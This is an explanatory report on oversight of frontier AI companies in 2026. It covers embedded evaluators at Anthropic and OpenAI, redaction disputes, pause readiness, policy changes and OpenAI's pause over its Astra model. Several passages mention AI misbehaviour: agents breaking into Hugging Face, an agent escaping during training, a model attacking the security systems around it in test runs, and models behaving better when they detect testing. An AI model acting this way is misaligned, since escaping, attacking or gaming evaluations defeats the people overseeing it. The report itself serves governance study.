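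EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a six-person METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The team can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information it defined beforehand, and it decides what falls within them.

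These terms allow METR to inspect and publish, but not to stop a training run or a release. No law requires Anthropic to keep the evaluators, so it could presumably remove them, though that would break a public commitment. Anthropic cites bank examiners as a precedent, but they work for regulators with legal powers. The company plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

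Anthropic's announcement also set a standard for independence: evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the standard on payment, but does less well on operations because it relies on the companies for free tokens and for access to anything unreleased.

### What METR found in October and November

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently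 ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that the methods behind the judgment would have detected a higher risk.

This kind of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve. The public version of the report was also too reassuring about Anthropic's monitoring, because Anthropic withheld examples that led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On November 5, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff had read a private version of the August report and other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the people who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

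Anthropic's private report was less certain than its public one. Brinsa writes that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public statement was accurate but misleading, and nobody outside Anthropic could have known this without reading the private version.

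METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, although Anthropic may have been about to reach the same decision anyway.

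The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing material. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

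METR had accepted much smaller redactions in 2025, when reviewing a model's capacity for sabotage. Evidence about the speed of research is harder to publish, because data that shows how AI accelerates a company's work may also show competitors how to do the same. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore believable, but it could also be used to hide bad news. METR could judge better than an outsider whether Anthropic was hiding bad news, and it was free to state its main conclusions about risk. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Readers had to accept METR's judgment, even though other experts might have disagreed about the same data. Cotra warned in September that the field could not develop safety standards if it had to rely on judgments that nobody else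 could examine.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from what employees choose to tell them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

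The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

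Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a rule about confidential information that Korbak broke while doing what he understood to be his job. A company that admits evaluators has to control its secrets, and Anthropic does so by redacting METR's reports. Without seeing the messages and the rules in force at the time, outsiders cannot tell whether the punishment was fair.

Three OpenAI employees lost their jobs in a dispute that involved communication with METR. Whoever was right, a cautious colleague who knows something METR should hear would now check with a manager first, and some would decide not to tell METR at all. Oppenheimer's hearing may have discouraged later advisers in the same way.

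### OpenAI's pilot program

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first trial. The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

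| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with a larger assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams use them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
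| Redactions | Anthropic decides, within categories set in advance | OpenAI may request them, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto over findings | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

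METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let METR look for misaligned behavior in that run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can examine the model at different stages of training. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

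Transluce has the most detailed published terms. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report publicly what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It cannot stop anything itself, but it can take disagreements above the managers it is assessing, to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

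The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the danger from models the public has not seen. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the board's committee will learn what it finds, but Transluce can't publish those findings.

Critics have focused on the rules about talking to employees. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their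 blind spots.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so publicly.

After the October dismissals, one advantage of a written list is that the employees on it know they may talk to the evaluators. Anyone else who wants to talk has to let the company know. At Peach Bottom, the NRC learned about the sleeping operators from engineers who went around the plant's managers. An OpenAI employee would have trouble giving Apollo a similar warning without the company knowing.

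Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he considers Altman's promise unmet. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

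### Pay, friendships and permission

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political writer Dave Karpf says he thinks embedded evaluators will lose their independence even under good terms. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the money, will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn comparable salaries, he expects the money to come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal.

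METR avoids some of these problems. Unlike Andersen, it takes no fees from the companies it assesses. It also has enough money to compete for junior staff. Its website lists 27 technical employees, and paying each of them $400,000 would cost $10.8 million a year. The $71 million that donors committed in 2026 would cover that for more than six years if METR spent it on nothing else. But METR could not match the eight- or nine-figure packages that Karpf says the best-known engineers receive. Its ban on gifts from company employees also would not address concerns about any donors who own shares in an AI company.

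The prospect of a future job creates a conflict of interest that is harder to deal with. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable now, regardless of who pays their salary. OpenAI's rules for its pilot include the usual remedies, cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. The study of American bank examiners found no sign that hopes of a job made state examiners lenient, but banks did not offer them several times their salary, as AI companies may offer evaluators.

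SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Some of the evidence comes from METR itself, which disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, Gyges thinks, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

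Gyges credits METR with candor, and its disclosure does help readers. Few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them know one another, so a stricter rule excluding everyone with friends at Anthropic might leave reviewers who understand its models less well. But Kwak's work on regulators suggests that friendship affects judgment without anyone noticing, so reviewers may have biases they don't know to disclose.

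METR's best defense against the charge that Anthropic has captured it is its published work. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's case was inadequate. Anthropic gave it desks in October, and METR then published two more critical reviews within three weeks. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to tell the public that Anthropic's report understated how fast the company's research was moving.

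However, in its 2025 review and in both of its reviews of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR exists to warn people about losing control of AI, so its agreement is more reassuring than the same verdict from a body with no such concern. But its need for continued access could make it more lenient, and outsiders cannot measure how much either the concern or the need for access affects its judgment. METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to keep training when the company wanted to go ahead, which would be harder for both sides than criticism of the quality of an argument.

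Karpf and Amodei agree on one remedy, although Karpf presents his essay as a rebuttal. Karpf says monitors inside banks work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier AI company. A legal right of entry would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. It would do less to keep evaluators from deferring to the company out of friendship or a wish to get along, since the New York Fed's examiners had legal authority and still deferred to the banks.

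## How an AI company would prepare to pause

METR can tell the public that a company's safety argument is weak, but only the company or a government can stop the training. *Pause readiness* means having in place the triggers, plans, money, staff arrangements and checks that would let a company stop development when needed. Without them, a company that sincerely wanted to pause might wait too long, or abandon the pause within weeks.

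### The parts of pause readiness

A *trigger* is an event or measurement that a company has agreed in advance should stop the work. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to make that choice during a panic. An AI company has no number as simple as a share price, so its trigger will usually be a judgment that a model can now do something dangerous. The people who make that judgment may have spent months building the model.

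Someone also needs the authority to order the pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI company name the person who can stop its training and publish the date the arrangement took effect, figures that outsiders can check, and evidence that someone has used or tested this power. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. One company could publish all this without revealing technical secrets or slowing down, so it doesn't need to wait for its rivals.

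The plan has to specify which work stops. A company could halt its largest training runs, all reinforcement learning, research on better training methods, or its own use of its newest model to write code. Each choice leaves other work going. If researchers keep improving training methods while the large runs are on hold, the next model may make a bigger jump when training resumes. The company would probably keep selling its existing models to help pay for the pause.

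A pause would be difficult to fund. In an invented example, a company earns $3 billion a month from its existing models and spends $4 billion, half of it on computing power it has contracted to buy for training. Investors cover the $1 billion shortfall because they expect better models. During a pause, the company would still owe money on its contracts, but investors would have less reason to cover the shortfall. Without their money, the company would need $12 billion in reserve to pause for a year. If some customers left for a rival's newer models and income fell to $2 billion a month, it would need $24 billion. Renting out the idle computers would reduce both figures.

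The people who were training the next model need other work, or many will leave for companies that are still training. The company also needs a way to verify that its rivals have stopped. Embedded evaluators could help with this if every company admitted them.

Finally, a pause needs conditions for resuming, which laws rarely supply. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 laws and other documents on governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained when it could start again.

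An episode in June 2026 shows how a specific condition for resuming can help a company end a pause. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had pointed to a method of getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, and access returned in stages by July 1. The episode is a limited guide to pausing development, though, because withdrawing finished models is simpler than stopping work on new ones, and Anthropic had a known flaw to fix.

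### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made a clear promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. If the company became able to build models before it could meet the required safeguards, it would "pause the scaling" or delay releasing new models. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

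In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary, although the policy set no money aside for this. During the pause, the company would work on the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep access to the models they already had.

Anthropic anticipated the argument that rivals would carry on. It wrote in a footnote to the policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own, because accepting it on those grounds could lead to a "race to the bottom."

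Anthropic's promise to pause was weaker than some people thought. A reply to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an explanation of the early policy, warned that readers were reading too much into statements about pausing. Anthropic could also revise the policy whenever it chose.

Later versions of the policy gave the company more discretion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) referred to internal safety procedures for incidents. In May 2025 Anthropic still promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. But its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker or simpler measures in the meantime if these gave the same assurance.

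The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the new version dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though it would have had that freedom without saying so.

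The version that took effect on July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promises to delay development only in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model, one that could dramatically speed up AI research:

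- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

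Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a pause may be needed most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The July policy has no clause about managing plans or finances for a pause.

The new policy may be more honest, since a company that would not stop alone should not say it will. But the 2023 promise had value because it did not depend on anyone else. Dropping the financial clause is harder to defend. The argument about rivals is a reason not to promise a pause in advance, but a company that hopes for a joint pause still needs the money and plans to take part in one.

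### OpenAI's clause and the scores for twelve companies

OpenAI's promise takes effect when a model reaches a level of danger the company calls Critical. At that level, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only at release. For cybersecurity, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

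This clause is firmer than anything in Anthropic's current policy because it does not depend on what competitors do. But it lets OpenAI decide whether a model is Critical, which safeguards are enough, and whether to change the framework.

Many companies have made vaguer promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 judgments. Under its criteria, a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot put the required safeguards in place.

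Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for every criterion would have scored 54%. On pausing, most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate," and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, but Anthropic scored 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer.

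The scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that actual practice may be better or worse. Scoring also takes judgment, and nuclear power had decades to develop the habits that AI companies lack. Anthropic's score predates its 2026 rewrite. Still, vague wording is a problem even if a company means well, because outsiders can't tell when it has broken its promise.

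The law may encourage vague policies. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own published policy. The fine is tiny for such a company, but a cautious lawyer would probably still recommend the wording "may consider," because the fine applies only to promises definite enough to break.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's clause was soon tested when the company disclosed on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that use them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.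 At the time, OpenAI was still investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, although Astra was not involved.

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| July, right after the break-in | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece |
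| August 7 | Paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules |
| By August 18 | Had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and said it would release the model soon, while still holding back some small experimental runs |

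Much of OpenAI kept working throughout its pause. The company says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it continued smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products and other research also continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of development over safety.

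It is less clear what triggered the slowdown. OpenAI's August 18 announcement gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the two-week pause as following the break-in. The pause therefore can't be credited entirely to the written clause, because a company whose agents had just attacked another firm would probably have stopped some work anyway. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the clause had an effect, since Astra had harmed nobody and OpenAI acted before it was sure the model was Critical.

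The announcements do not name the person who decided to stop or resume. Altman defended the pause publicly and Pachocki explained it to reporters, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would want to know which of them, if either, could have ordered it alone.

OpenAI did set out a clear rule for smaller stops. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in most companies the person who wants to stop has to prove the danger. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

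To justify resuming, OpenAI cited stronger barriers around its training systems, wider monitoring and better behavior by Astra. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, while Sol refused 59%.

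These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided that the results were good enough. It published the results on September 1, four days after restarting the large run. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. By August 18 the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to update rules that dated mostly from 2023, but it was changing the standard while deciding whether it had met that standard.

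Reactions were mostly favorable. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and said pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. He also said how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

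The episode is good evidence that a large AI company can interrupt its most important training, keep its customers and start again. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped during training. But the longest confirmed pauses lasted only weeks, the company knew what engineering work it had to finish before resuming, and its income continued. A pause to work on a research problem that nobody knows how to solve would be much harder to sustain.

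### Anthropic's threshold in November

In November, Anthropic crossed its own policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, with different consequences. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to the work. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of much of the speedup.

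The policy measures progress by multiplication. If a year of added computing power and better methods normally has the same effect as making a model nine times larger, a year at double the rate would have the effect of making it 81 times larger (9 × 9), the same as two ordinary years. Anthropic revised the threshold in July so that AI's help would not count if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

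The July policy did not automatically require Anthropic to pause when it said on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The policy does require an outside review of any risk report on such models if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical AI development, have AI search them for signs of sabotage, pursue ambitious security research, and test Claude's behavior more systematically.

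The two promises to delay probably did not apply either. OpenAI's own figures showed that its progress had sped up sharply, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close. Pachocki's September warning about alignment and monitoring also makes it hard to argue that every competitor had contained the risk.

The loss figures that Anthropic published in December could help companies agree on a limit, but publishing them does not slow anyone down.

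The advantage of a threshold that can be met by expected progress is that the company may have warning before the danger arrives. It could use that time to build up cash, plan other work for its researchers and negotiate with competitors. The July policy calls for better security and monitoring at this point, but not for any of those preparations.

### Shares, careers and contracts

Employees could make a pause fail even if the chief executive supported it. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who train frontier models have high status, long experience and knowledge that competitors want. If a pause leaves them with nothing to do, they can join a competitor that is still training and speed up its work. The paused company then loses its best researchers, and the danger moves to the competitor.

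Employees can also resist a pause before they leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. The essay says a sudden pause could provoke a backlash of similar size, and a chief executive who foresees that has a reason never to call one.

Shares give AI researchers a further reason to resist a long pause, since much of their wealth may depend on future profits that the pause would reduce. A researcher who spends a year away from frontier training also falls behind in a field that changes every few months. People who have worked toward the next model for a year usually want to see it finished, as the weapons scientists did once they had a working design for the hydrogen bomb.

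Investors and suppliers add pressure from outside. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it over many years. Anthropic will need fast-growing income to pay for that. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders would buy in expectation of better models.

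Customers are a smaller obstacle at first, because they can keep using the current model, as OpenAI's customers did in August. During a longer pause, businesses that can easily switch suppliers would start moving to whichever company had a better model.

### Preparing the staff

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests several remedies, and readers who commented on it added others.

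A company could warn its staff when a pause becomes likely, perhaps by letting them bet on one in an internal prediction market. A warning would give people time to adjust, but it would also give the most impatient researchers time to find jobs elsewhere. Once the company's shares trade publicly, the odds of a pause would be valuable inside information. A general plan that everyone knows about in advance would avoid some of these problems.

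The plan could give each employee a "pause role," a project to join if training stops. Software companies often reorganize large teams, and many people's work would hardly change, since someone who keeps servers running can do so whatever the servers are used for. The main difficulty is that the work needed depends on the reason for the pause. In August OpenAI mostly needed security engineering, but a model that hid its goals from researchers would require very different skills. A company with a large share of its staff already on safety research could absorb the others more easily than one with a small safety team.

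People who were racing to build a model may not be the right ones to judge whether it is safe to continue. They know the systems best, but they also gain the most from ending the pause. They could do much of the safety work if somebody else decided when to resume.

Paid leave would suit people who don't want a new role, and it is cheap compared with computing power. Paying 500 researchers $1 million each to stay home for a year would cost $500 million, about 4% of the $12 billion reserve in the earlier example. One commenter objected that this keeps talent off the market only until other people learn the same skills, and that AI may replace the missing researchers anyway. Paid leave would therefore work better for a pause of months than of several years.

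Companies could also pay people more in cash and less in shares, or buy back employees' existing shares. This addresses the conflict of interest most directly, but it uses up money that the company would need to survive a pause. A public share offering may partly achieve the same result at less cost to the company, because employees who can sell their shares and invest elsewhere have less to lose from a halt.

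### Why a company may not stop alone

A company can solve its staffing and financial problems and still refuse to pause, even if it prefers a joint pause to any other outcome. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome would be for one company.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 8 | 0 |
| The company continues | 6 | 4 |

The company prefers a joint pause to every other outcome, even winning the race, because it fears what it might build. Pausing alone is the worst outcome, because the company would lose its position and the danger would remain.

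Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance its rival will pause. Pausing is then worth 4.8 on average (0.6 × 8), and continuing is worth 5.2 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4), so it continues. If the rival reasons the same way, both continue and score 4 each, although both wanted to stop. Each company will pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Verification can make them that sure, which is why Anthropic made it a condition of its offer to pause.

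Preparing to pause also helps, because a company with savings and a plan for its staff will suffer less damage if it pauses alone. If that raises the score for pausing alone from 0 to 2, then at the same 60% chance, pausing is worth 5.6 and the company pauses. The confidence it needs falls from two-thirds to one-half. A company that prepares is therefore more likely to join a pause, and a rival that can see the preparations has more reason to expect it to.

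The result changes if winning the race is worth more than a joint pause. If the 6 were a 10, the company would continue even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. Verification alone cannot solve it, and the companies would also need a penalty large enough to make cheating unattractive. Which set of numbers is more realistic depends on how dangerous each company's leaders believe the next models are, and public statements are poor evidence of what they believe.

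### Conditional pledges and coordinated pausing

A conditional pledge applies the same reasoning to individual researchers. Each signer promises to stop work on more capable models, but only once enough others have signed. If 400 researchers matter most and the pledge takes effect at 300 signatures, the first person to sign risks little, because nobody has to stop until 299 others have joined. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until then, so employers could not punish the early signers.

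The pledge should cover researchers at several companies, or it would give the lead to companies whose staff had not signed. It would also be hard to enforce. People could sign when the target looked far off and change their minds when it came close, and they could disagree about which work counts. The July statement shows that employees can organize across companies, but signing it didn't require them to give anything up. For a pledge to work, researchers would have to sign it while companies still depend on them.

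Companies could make a similar arrangement among themselves. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in 2023 under the name *coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
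4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put suitable precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety standards.

The scheme improves on a general promise to slow down because it ties the pause to evidence and limits it to related work. It also gives a company less reason to hide a danger it finds in its own model, because its rivals must stop too. In the versions Alaga and Schuett consider, developers could follow the scheme voluntarily under public pressure, sign a formal agreement, hire the same auditor, or be required by law to take part. A legal requirement would be the hardest to escape, but the voluntary version is the easiest to start because an agreement between competitors could break competition law.

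The events of August show where a voluntary pause is weakest. OpenAI tested Astra, found a dangerous ability, paused some of its work, added safeguards and resumed. It also announced the finding, so its competitors knew about it within a day. A week later, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

Anthropic may have been right, since its models and safeguards were different. But any company could say the same after a rival's model failed a test. The developers would have to agree beforehand on how similar two models must be for one company's bad result to stop the other's work, and on who compares them. A company that expects to be ahead has little reason to accept a broad definition of "similar," so the best time to settle it is before anyone knows whose model will fail first.
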